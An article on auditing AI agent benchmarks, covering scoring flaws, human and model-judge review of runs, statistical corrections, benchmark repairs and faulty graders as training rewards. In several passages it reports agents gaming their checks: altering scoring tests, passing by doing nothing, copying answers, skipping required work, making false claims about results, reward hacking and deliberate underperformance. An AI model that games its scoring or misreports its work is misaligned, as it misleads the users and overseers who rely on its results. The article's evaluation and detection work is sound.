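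The researchers then applied the whole checklist to ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Main problem found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | Tests that pass wrong repairs |
| SWE-Lancer | Paid freelance programming jobs | Agents could alter the scoring tests, so a perfect score was possible without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Too little variety in the test inputs |
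| BIRD | Database queries | Ambiguous questions and wrong keys |
| Cybench | Security exercises | None in the tasks or the scoring |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning competitions | Instructions omit software versions |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | No automatic reference solution |
| τ-bench | Customer service | Passes for doing nothing or printing the database |
| WebArena | Website tasks | Loose text matching and an unreliable judge, adding 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points |
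| OSWorld | Desktop work | Tasks broken by changes to websites |

Seven of the ten benchmarks failed at least one item on task validity, seven failed at least one on outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Only GAIA had published the score of a trivial agent (a search engine), although this is one of the easiest items on the list to satisfy.

For KernelBench, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write extra tests, checked them by hand and ran them on code that an earlier project had published. The original tests had varied the values in the inputs but not the inputs' shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues report that the original tests overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. Kang describes the same result differently, saying that 31 percent of the programs that passed were wrong. The two statements agree only if nearly every program passed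 the original tests.

The researchers also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, their own benchmark of attacks on vulnerable websites. One check counted evidence of an attempted attack as proof that it worked, which inflated results by 32.5 percent. Another check had an unintended shortcut, which the researchers noticed because agents passed the check every time. Removing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10 percent.

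*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an automated tool that searched ten popular agent benchmarks for scoring flaws and found 219.

### Which defects developers have fixed

The revised CVE-Bench includes the repairs. τ-bench's developers have stopped idle agents from passing in some areas but not in others. An idle agent fails the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) compares the scoring rules of two τ²-bench releases. Since March 2026, 112 of the 114 retail tasks have had a field for written assertions that a language model judges, but 72 of those fields are empty. The airline tasks still use only the database and the required strings for scoring, so an agent that ends the conversation immediately can pass a task that should end in a refusal.

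Sierra's announcement of the τ³-bench corrections does not mention agents passing tasks by doing nothing. τ-bench's scoring function leaves the reference solution's database in place. Chen reports that someone has proposed a fix, which is switched off by default. τ²-bench avoids the fault by scoring each run in a fresh environment.

Zhu and colleagues caution that their findings hold only for the versions they examined. It is worth rerunning the relevant probe before quoting their figures for a current release of WebArena, KernelBench, SWE-Lancer or OSWorld.

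### A rule that passes every probe

Even a rule that gives all five probes the expected score can reward the wrong outcome. In one τ-bench task, the answer key wrongly includes a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. An idle agent and an agent that prints the database both fail because they issue no certificate, and the reference replay passes. If the person writing the other two probes misreads the policy as the key's author did, a second solution that issues the $150 certificate after different look-ups passes, and a run that issues a $100 certificate fails. All five scores are what the auditor expected, but an agent that follows the policy fails.

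The accuracy of a probe's "known" score therefore depends on how well the auditor understood the task. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist has the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues marked τ-bench's answer key as correct because its developers had checked it by hand, but Cuadron and colleagues later found errors in it.

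## Reading recorded runs and estimating how often the score is wrong

Probe agents can show that a scoring rule makes a particular mistake, but not how often it makes that mistake with real agents. To find out, people have to read a sample of recorded runs and decide whether each one met the task specification.

### Drawing the sample and hiding the score

Suppose an agent has made 1,000 runs, of which the benchmark passed 600 and failed 400. An auditor draws 100 runs at random from the passes and 100 from the fails, to make sure there are enough of both. If only 5 percent of the runs had passed, a simple random sample of 200 would contain about ten passes, too few to estimate how often a pass is wrong.

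The auditor then shuffles the two samples together and removes the scores and any messages from the scoring program, because a reader who knows that the benchmark failed a run will tend to look for a reason why. For the same reason, the two readers work from the annotators' independent outcomes instead of the answer key. Each reader independently reads the request, the policy, the full record and the final state of the environment, then chooses one of four answers for each run: it met the specification, it did not, the task was impossible, or the record is insufficient to decide. The readers discuss their disagreements before anyone reveals the scores.

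Showing that faults are rare takes fewer runs than estimating how often they occur. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) calculate that reading about 75 runs is enough to rule out a fault rate above 5 percent, provided that the readers find no faults and would notice 80 percent of any faults present. At a fault rate of 5 percent, each run has a 4 percent chance of revealing a fault, so 75 clean runs would occur less than 5 percent of the time. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 200 runs if the true rate is below 10 percent.

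Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, also advise deciding first what the analysis is for. Someone looking for agents that delete databases needs only a few confirmed cases and can discard false alarms by hand, so the main danger is missing a case. Both missed cases and false alarms matter when the goal is to estimate an error rate.

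Readers' agreement needs a correction for chance. If 95 percent of runs are fine, a reader who approves everything without looking agrees with a careful one 95 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure for two fixed readers, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement gives a score of 0 to a careless reader whose labels match only as often as expected by chance. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no such measure.

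### An audit of 150 failed computer-use runs

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues published an audit of 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. They judged 23 of the verdicts (15.3 percent) wrong. Sixteen were false fails (10.7 percent of the sample) and seven came from broken tasks (4.7 percent). The evidence for another five runs was inconclusive.

| Benchmark | Failed runs examined | False fails | Broken tasks | Share of verdicts wrong |
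|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

WebArena's text matching rejected acceptable answers, and OSWorld's checks missed alternative solutions. AssistantBench sends agents to the live web, where some ran into search engines that didn't work or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. WorkArena had no scoring errors in 24 runs, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 12 percent.

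A different random sample would have given a slightly different total. The usual approximation for a 95 percent interval is

0.153 ± 1.96 × √(0.153 × 0.847 / 150) = 0.153 ± 0.058

which is about 10 to 21 percent. Dong and colleagues use the Wilson method, which is more accurate for small shares, and get 10.4 to 22.0 percent. Neither interval describes failed runs in general, because the researchers took a fixed number from each benchmark.

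The intervals also leave out disagreement between readers, which was about as large. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model labelled all 150 runs. Two groups of people then labelled 104 of them, including every run on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure. Claude considered the benchmark's verdict wrong on 7.7 percent of those 104 runs, GPT-5.5 and one human group each on 13.5 percent, and the other human group on 20.2 percent. The two human groups gave the same verdict on 85.6 percent of the runs, but their kappa was only 0.59. These runs were deliberately chosen to be hard, so agreement on ordinary runs was probably higher.

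The number of false fails found also depends on what the readers can see. When the researchers removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. The human readers couldn't see the models' labels, but they almost certainly knew the benchmarks' verdicts, because the sample contained only runs scored as failures.

A sample of only failed runs cannot correct a score, because without reading the passes too, no one can tell whether the true rate is higher or lower than the reported one. Suppose an agent passes 60 percent of its runs, and 10.7 percent of its failed runs are really successes. Correcting those adds 0.40 × 0.107, or about 4 percentage points. The true rate is then about 64 percent if every pass is right, about 60 percent, as reported, if 7 percent of the passes are false, and about 52 percent if 20 percent are false.

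### From error rates to a corrected score

In the sample of 200 runs, suppose the readers reject 10 of the 100 passes and accept 15 of the 100 fails. Applied to all 1,000 runs, those shares give:

| | Benchmark passed | Benchmark failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the specification | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Did not meet it | 60 | 340 | 400 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The true success rate is 60 percent, the same as the reported rate, even though the benchmark scored 120 runs incorrectly. Because only 200 runs were read, the estimate has a margin of error of about ±4.5 percentage points.

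This is enough to correct the score of the agent whose runs people read. Correcting another agent's score without reading its runs requires two different rates. Let *f* be the share of true successes that the benchmark marks as failures, and *g* the share of true failures that it marks as successes. In the table, *f* is 60/600, or 0.10, and *g* is 60/400, or 0.15.

If *p* is an agent's true success rate, the benchmark passes a share 1 − *f* of its successes and a share *g* of its failures. The reported pass rate *q* is therefore

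q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Multiplying out gives q = g + p(1 − f − g), and solving for *p* gives

p = (q − g) / (1 − f − g)

Epidemiologists know this as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to scores from model judges, but the same algebra works for any pass/fail grader.

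With *f* = 0.10 and *g* = 0.15, the denominator is 0.75.

| Reported rate | Calculation | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.75 | 0.87 |

The same scoring rule makes a weak agent look better than it is and a strong agent look worse. The two errors cancel only when the true rate is g/(f + g), which is 0.60 here.

The shares of passes and fails that are wrong are easy to confuse with *f* and *g*, but they change with the agent's success rate. In the first agent's sample, 10 percent of passes and 15 percent of fails were wrong, and *f* and *g* happen to have the same two values. Applying those shares to an agent that scores 0.80 gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.75, which lowers the estimate when it should be raised. A stronger agent has more successes for the rule to reject and fewer failures for it to accept, so if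 *f* and *g* stay the same, 2.5 percent of this agent's passes and 43 percent of its fails are wrong.

The same distinction explains why two published figures seem to conflict. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had six experts label 1,302 web-agent runs, both passes and fails. The benchmarks' own rules had failed 44 percent of the runs that the experts considered successful. Dong and colleagues, who took 93 of their runs from this collection, instead measured the share of fails that were false, which was about 11 percent.

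Suppose 25 of 100 runs are successful. A rule with the error rates that Lù and colleagues measured passes about 14 of the successful runs and three of the failed ones. It fails the other 83 runs, including 11 successful ones, so about 13 percent of its fail verdicts are wrong. That is close to the percentage Dong and colleagues found.

The formula can also give impossible answers. With the rates above, a reported score of 0.95 becomes 1.07, which means that *f* or *g* is wrong for that agent. Errors grow as the denominator shrinks. If *f* and *g* are both 0.40, the denominator is 0.20, and a 2-point error in the reported rate becomes a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

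### When the error rates differ between agents

Suppose the reported scores are 60 percent for agent A and 64 percent for agent B. Both agents have an *f* of 0.10, but agent B often makes promises that the scoring rule doesn't check, so its *g* is 0.30 while agent A's is 0.15.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 60% | 64% |
| Corrected with each agent's own error rates | 60% | 57% |
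| Corrected with the average of their error rates | 56% | 61% |

Agent B is actually weaker, but the averaged correction increases its lead from 4 points to 6. A shared correction subtracts the same *g* from both scores and divides both by 1 − *f* − *g*. As long as that divisor is positive, the correction can widen the gap but can't reverse the ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem for model judges whose error rates differ between the models they grade.

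How often the score is wrong can differ greatly between agents. On a benchmark of professional tasks, Sediqin and colleagues looked for passes in which the agent had supplied the right answer without doing the work. They found one among Claude Opus 5's 22 passes and ten among GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. Cao and colleagues also found that rates of corrupt success in customer service varied widely between models. An auditor comparing two agents with similar scores therefore needs a separate sample of runs from each.

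### Using a model judge to read more runs

Two people can read 200 runs, but not 20,000. A model judge can process all of them and flag those that appear wrongly scored. People then have to check some of the flagged runs and some of the unflagged ones, because checking only the flagged runs would reveal the judge's false alarms but not the wrong scores it missed.

Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 runs, and people read 25 flagged runs and 25 unflagged ones. They find 20 faulty runs in the first sample and one in the second. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives an estimated 80 faulty runs among the flagged and 36 among the unflagged, so the judge caught about 80 of 116, or 69 percent. The raw counts, 20 of 21, overstate the judge's accuracy because the unflagged group is nine times larger. If the readers had found two faulty runs in the unflagged sample instead of one, the estimate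 would have dropped to 53 percent. A reliable estimate therefore requires reading many unflagged runs.

Mohl and colleagues used this method to test model judges on five agent benchmarks, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged runs per benchmark. The judges looked for four flaws that can make a score misleading.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: caught | GPT-5.4: false alarms | Claude Sonnet 4.6: caught | Claude Sonnet 4.6: false alarms |
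|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 16% | 42% | 5% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% | 3% | 45% | 11% |
| Answer easy to guess | 93% | 14% | 44% | 6% |
| Broken tool or environment | 74% | 11% | 17% | 8% |

The false-alarm columns give the share of sound runs that the judge flagged. Flagging a run when either model flagged it raised the share of format problems caught to 61 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 13 percent. These figures may be too favourable, because the human reviewers could see the judges' output while they graded.

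Many false alarms happened because the judges lacked information about what the benchmark was meant to test. They flagged almost every run on CVE-Bench for access to hidden information, but finding hidden information is part of attacking a website. On CORE-Bench, they reported missing software packages as a fault, although installing the packages is part of the task. Judges need the record of the run and a description of the benchmark's purpose.

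The judges also found problems that are hard to notice without reading runs. One CORE-Bench task asks the agent to run three scripts and report the label of the orange line in the resulting plot. GPT-5.4 read the label in the plotting script and never ran the analysis. Because its answer was correct, comparing it with the answer key could not have revealed the skipped analysis.

A model can also audit the tasks. An outside auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, and asked it to rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. It gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The auditor read those tasks, rejected two of the ratings and lacked the expertise to judge three others. Terminal-Bench's developers had spent an average of three hours reviewing each task. In the lowest-rated task, the agent has to find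 lost changes to a website in its version history and merge them. The tests check only the files' contents, and the agent can see a folder with finished copies, so it could pass by copying them. The audit doesn't show how often agents take this shortcut, so it gives no value for *g*.

METR (2025) assembled MALT, a set of 10,919 agent runs for testing how well judges detect cheating, rather than scoring errors. People reviewed 2,690 of the runs, and METR released 7,179 publicly. The best judges caught 80 to 90 percent of the runs with bad behaviour while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. But METR produced most of the examples of deliberate underperformance by instructing a model to behave that way, and says that these are often obvious.

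In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. With false alarms again at 5 percent, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to raise its score, and about 80 percent of the deliberate underperformance. Catching more of the remaining cases meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that the judges are useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for tasks that require catching nearly every case.

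Both conclusions follow from the numbers when faults are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 passes are false. A judge that catches 80 percent of them, with 5 percent false alarms, flags 160 false passes and 490 good ones. Only about a quarter of its flags are right, and it misses 40 false passes. But the correction formula still recovers the overall rate from the 650 flags:

(0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02

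But the estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the auditor assumes a 4 percent rate, the same 650 flags give an estimate of 3.3 percent false passes instead of 2 percent.

Judges can also be biased toward the agent. Hall and Thompson quote METR's investigators, who used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of agents involved in a hacking incident and found that it often adopted the agent's perspective uncritically. That would be a serious weakness in a judge looking for false passes, because an agent that has misinformed a customer usually describes its work as a success.

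A model judge used in place of the benchmark's rules also makes errors, but different ones. Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges on their expert-labelled web runs, and at least 30 percent of the runs that each judge passed were failures. The best judge recognised 83 percent of the true successes, compared with 56 percent for the benchmarks' rules. By contrast, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports that on difficult office tasks from the same collection, a judge running on o4-mini was right about 90 percent of the runs it passed but recognised only 17 percent of the successes. All these judges ran on models that are now old, so a current judge needs its own test.

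### Separating scoring faults from unstable results

A pass can be correct and still be a poor guide to what the agent will do next time. In the study they published in October 2026, Sediqin and colleagues checked both things. They tested five agents on Agents' Last Exam, the benchmark of professional tasks mentioned above, and applied the same four checks to five sets of public runs on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Adding up their results for each agent gives:

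| Reason for distrusting a pass | Agents' Last Exam (84 passes) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (180 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the grader did not confirm it | 34 | 24 |
| The answer had no traceable work behind it, or the check reached no verdict | 31 | 19 |
| The agent made a serious false claim about its result | 7 | 12 |
| The result changed over five repeated runs | 20 | 68 |
| None of these | 19 | 76 |

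A pass can appear in several rows. Only the first row directly tests the scoring, and it includes passes that may well be correct but whose grader could not run offline. The second row contains false passes if the user wanted the agent to work out the answer. The last reason, a changed result, is not a scoring fault, because an agent that completes a task in three of five attempts has earned all three passes.

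Unstable results also distort an average much less than they distort a single verdict. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, unstable passes tended to get lower scores and recorded failures higher ones. Across all tasks, the mean score rose by no more than 0.03 for any agent. The two effects largely cancel because recorded passes include the lucky runs and recorded failures the unlucky ones, whereas false passes and false fails cancel only by coincidence.

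On Agents' Last Exam, 45 of the 84 passes would still fail a check other than stability even if instability were the only problem with all 20 unstable passes. The same calculation for Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives at least 36 of 180 passes. Scoring faults and unearned answers were therefore the larger problem on Agents' Last Exam, while instability was the most common problem on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Sediqin and colleagues confirmed by hand all 63 runs that the check for traceable work had flagged for two of the agents on Agents' Last Exam. To look for missed cases, they planted correct answers in runs that the check had cleared. It caught 36 of 38 when the answer appeared in the output, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written it. The number of unearned passes is therefore probably too low.

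The stability check gives different results when repeated. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results varied on 25 percent of 87 tasks in one round of repeats, and on 46 percent of 50 of those tasks in another.

Graders can also be faulty. *Veritas* (2026) tested the scoring programs for 82 tasks in Agents' Last Exam by submitting specially written answers, and 27 of the programs accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. One task involves assigning transactions to customers, but its scoring program compares only five totals. The program gives full marks to a submission that assigns every transaction to "unknown customer", and would do so on every rerun.

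### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody should trust an agent benchmark without log analysis, the systematic study of what the agent received, did and produced. Their main example uses runs from 13 models on τ-bench's airline section. They began with tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. They used these tasks to develop criteria for two model judges, which saw each run and the answer key but not the score. The researchers then checked each task by hand.

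They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent would pass five times in a row from 20.8 to 40.0 percent. Because the search started from failures, it was better suited to finding false fails than false passes, and a task that every agent wrongly passed would not have stood out.

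In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores for passing five times in a row, but in the logs GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark needs log analysis, because designers can't foresee every route an agent will take. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 shortcut, which survived hours of review, supports them. But many of the faults in this benchmark and others came to light through reading the tasks or running simple probes, which takes less effort. Logs are hardest to replace for problems that arise during a run, such as the CAPTCHAs on AssistantBench.

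Another objection is that only results matter in the real world, so an unexpected route to success is still a success. Kirgis and colleagues respond that a benchmark is supposed to predict future behaviour, and a lucky shortcut may not work next time. This response is convincing when an agent guesses or copies an answer, but weaker when it finds a legitimate solution the designers overlooked. A careful reader should accept that kind of solution.

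The last objection is that large-scale log analysis depends on model judges, which make mistakes and cost money to run. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a finished record is much easier than completing the task. Mohl and colleagues' results only partly support this, since GPT-5.4 caught 93 percent of the runs with guessable answers but only 25 percent of those with an unclear format. A judge like that can help estimate an error rate once people have measured how much it misses, but it can't certify that a benchmark is sound.

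The money and time required depend on how much someone needs to read. METR's investigators spent about $400,000 on model use to analyse some 1,300 very long records from the hacking incident. For an ordinary benchmark with shorter runs, a sample is enough. If each run takes 15 minutes to read, two people who each read all 200 runs in the sample will spend about 50 hours apiece.

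## Correcting a scoring rule and reporting the scores

When an audit finds a defect, a benchmark's developers can change the answer key, change the checks, reword the task or drop it. Their choice determines the work needed to compare new scores with old ones.

### Four ways to repair a task

In the online shop's kettle task, the customer would accept a refund to either of two cards, but the answer key lists only the first. The scoring rule also never checks whether the customer agreed to the return.

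| Repair | Example | How to update an old score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the answer key | Accept a refund to either card | Score the saved runs again |
| Change the checks | Require a yes before the return | Score the saved runs again, if they include the messages |
| Reword the task | The customer asks for the first card | Run the agents again |
| Drop the task | Leave the kettle out | Recalculate the average from the results for each task |

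A new answer key or check doesn't change what the agent saw, so its old runs are still attempts at the same task. Rewording the task makes it a different task, sometimes a much easier one. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, researchers added missing requirements to coding tasks and had a small model attempt each one eight times. The model succeeded an average of 2.1 more times per task than before, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. In one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven.

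Dropping tasks is the easiest repair to apply to old scores, but it can change who leads. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed flagged tasks from five public leaderboards. The scores moved enough to matter for rankings, even when it removed only tasks with major faults.

Repairs can also introduce new errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards. In one, language models wrote tests to close gaps in coding benchmarks, and 62 percent of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference patch. Developers should therefore rerun the reference solution and a second correct solution after every repair. A drop in scores, like the one after the CVE-Bench revision, doesn't mean the agents got worse.

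Each repaired version of a benchmark needs its own label. Terminal-Bench began a policy of regular updates that fix and add tasks with version 3.0, so a score without a release number could refer to any of several sets of tasks.

### Runs that the program never scored

Even a correct scoring rule gives wrong results if the program doesn't apply it to every run. Yangze Liu found such a case on Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) and describes it in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*.

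HAL tested models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds (a scaffold is the software that connects a model to its tools). The Tool-Calling scaffold is specific to τ-bench, while the Generalist agent is meant for many benchmarks. On HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, o4-mini at its high reasoning setting scored 56 percent with Tool-Calling and 18 percent with the Generalist agent. A reader could easily have concluded from these scores that general-purpose agents are bad at customer service.

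τ-bench compares the database with the answer key only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a tool that ends it, such as a transfer to a human, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop marker. The Generalist agent instead finished its work, sent one closing message and exited. Unless it had transferred the customer, the marker usually never came, so the comparison didn't run and HAL recorded a failure. The program scored 98 percent of Tool-Calling's runs but only 51 percent of the Generalist agent's.

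Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the unscored runs, without calling any model. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist agent's success rate rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Across the nine models tested with both scaffolds, Tool-Calling's 13-point lead became a tie, though it still led for seven of them, mostly by a few points.

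Most of the gain came from tasks that count as passed when the database is left unchanged, and Tool-Calling had always received credit for these. On tasks that require a change, the Generalist agent's pass rate rose from 0.28 to 0.33. All 23 newly passing runs on those tasks contain the required change, so HAL had recorded solved tasks as failures.

This differs from a wrong rule because the key and the checks were the same for both scaffolds. Reading the task files would not have revealed the problem, which depended on how an agent ended the conversation. Leaving the unscored runs out of the average would not have fixed it either, because the scored runs were not a random sample. The Generalist agent's rate would have been about 0.59 (0.30 / 0.51). Without rescoring, one could only say that the true rate was between 0.30, if every unscored run had failed, and 0.79, if every one had passed.

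Liu found two more errors on HAL. The leaderboard had counted some model calls twice, which doubled the reported cost of 70 of 134 runs. One run listed at $149.98 had actually cost $74.99. The saved records also contained actions that the agent never took, which would have badly misled anyone using them to study agent behavior. The cause was the replay fault that Chen described in τ-bench's scorer, and it affected 68 percent of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed it carrying out the whole reference solution.

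Liu reported the errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7, HAL's maintainers replied that they had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist scores as lower bounds that are not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's. The maintainers responded quickly, but the published numbers and the archived records had not changed by early November. Someone who downloaded the records earlier, or copied a score into a report, won't see the notes.

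### Scoring old runs with a new release

τ³-bench, which Sierra released in March 2026, is version 1.0.0 of the τ²-bench software with more than 75 task fixes. According to the project's README, the fixes removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, corrected impossible constraints and added missing fallback behaviour. The README credits the audit by Cuadron and colleagues as their basis. Sierra's announcement also credits outside contributors, including Anthropic. The two disagree about which tasks changed. The README lists airline, retail and banking, while the announcement lists airline, retail and telecom.

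The README also recommends a "base" task set that matches the original τ-bench structure. This helps people run the same list of tasks, but the scores still aren't comparable because some of those tasks now have different answer keys.

Liu measured the effect on the airline tasks. Version 1.0.0 changed the scoring criteria of 14 of the 50 tasks but did not change the database or the policy. When Liu applied the new criteria to 800 older runs by four models, 77 verdicts changed, some from pass to fail and some from fail to pass. The changes in the models' scores ranged from −7 to +2.5 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The change log lists the task fixes but includes no warning against comparing scores across the two versions.

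These changed verdicts are not necessarily corrections. If a fix also clarified what the customer wants, applying the new criteria to an old run scores the agent against a request the customer never made in that run. Those tasks have to be rerun to be scored fairly.

Version 1.0.1 changed the scoring of the banking tasks, this time with a warning and a table of scores before and after the change. No run that Liu rescored went from pass to fail, but the correction helped some models more than others, so Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

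The same rescoring command failed badly on four files of telecom runs. In these runs the agent works alone and operates the phone itself, but the program treated them as ordinary conversations and rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools. The files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points. The program issued warnings about individual tool calls but still printed a final score. To prevent this, Liu proposes that rescoring stop with an error when too many replayed tool calls return different results from the original run.

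### What to publish with a score

Readers can rarely detect such problems from a published score. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score. This omission can matter when comparing agents. Two coding agents built on the same version of GPT-4o were 15.6 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, but one submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, while the other submitted none for only four. Counting only submitted patches reduces the gap to 13.3 points.

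The choice of checks matters more. When Masters and colleagues rescored the same τ-bench runs by comparing tool calls instead of final databases, scores changed by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. They propose publishing a "rollout card" with the records of the runs, the rule behind each score and a list of what the rule left out.

Few papers identify the exact version of the scorer. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) rated how fully benchmark papers describe their own tests. Eight agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. None of the eight gave a fingerprint that others could use to confirm they had the same software environment. One person did all the ratings, and a high rating doesn't mean the test is sound.

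A human audit is more convincing if the auditor can't choose which runs to read after seeing the results. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) fixed its sampling plan in advance and published a fingerprint of it. The author then reviewed 84 answers without knowing which model had written them or how the program had scored them. A second reader would have made the audit stronger.

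| What to publish | Who proposes it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The reward basis and how the checks combine | Masters and colleagues | A few lines; publishing the full records also takes storage and the removal of private data |
| The version of the scorer and the tasks | Liu; Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi | One line, plus keeping old versions available |
| The share of runs scored | Liu | A few lines of code |
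| An audit sample with error rates | Ganhotra; *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | About 50 hours for each of two readers |
| A second score on the cleaned tasks | Ganhotra; *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* | Little once someone has audited the tasks, but fewer tasks make the score less precise |
| Old runs scored under both versions | Liu | No model calls, but it requires saved runs and working copies of both scorers |

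Princeton already does some of this on its leaderboard, where it publishes scores on the cleaned airline set alongside scores on all 50 tasks. It also warns readers about the faulty tasks on its *τ-bench (airline, original)* page. Comparing versions can take some setup because, according to EvalScope, τ²-bench and τ³-bench can't share one software installation.

Ganhotra wants the same rules for companies' internal benchmarks, such as OpenAI's Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on it, but did not disclose what the tasks were or how they were checked. Readers of an audit trail for a private benchmark would still have to trust the company, but they would at least know what it had checked.

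A developer with little time should first report the scorer's version and the share of runs scored. Both take almost no effort to report, and anyone reading HAL's airline results would have had reason for caution if the score had been given as "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%". Masters and colleagues acknowledge that a company can make all of these disclosures and still choose the benchmark or rule that makes its model look good.

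### When the rule becomes a training reward

A flawed rule does a different kind of harm when developers train a model on its verdicts. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* receives an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

where r_i is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each fail about −0.6. A false pass is reinforced exactly as strongly as a real one. If all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

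Random errors do surprisingly little damage. In terms of the error rates *f* (successes wrongly failed) and *g* (failures wrongly passed) from the formula for correcting a score,

expected reward = g + (1 − f − g) × correct reward

Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant *g* and leaves the useful signal multiplied by 1 − *f* − *g*. With *f* at 0.10 and *g* at 0.15, the signal is three-quarters of its full strength, so the main effect is slower learning. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model on short programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of attempts. Reversing the results for 20 percent of the groups lowered performance by less than one percentage point on average, though given the uncertainty, the loss could be almost three points.

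But faults in a scoring rule are rarely random. A wrong answer key is wrong on every attempt, and a rule that doesn't check promises never penalizes a broken one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such faults by training models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. A grader that rejected correct answers in one format only delayed learning, because the models learned to avoid the format. A grader that accepted anything containing the word "Certainly" held the success rate at 64 percent, compared with 86 percent under a correct grader. When the accepted word was "python", the rate fell to less than 1 percent. The model had learned to write imitation code followed by an invented result.

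These outcomes depended on how often the model already produced the rewarded behaviour and how much more reward that behaviour received than an honest attempt. The grader's initial error rate did not predict them. A false pass that the model can trigger on every task is therefore dangerous even if it is rare at first.

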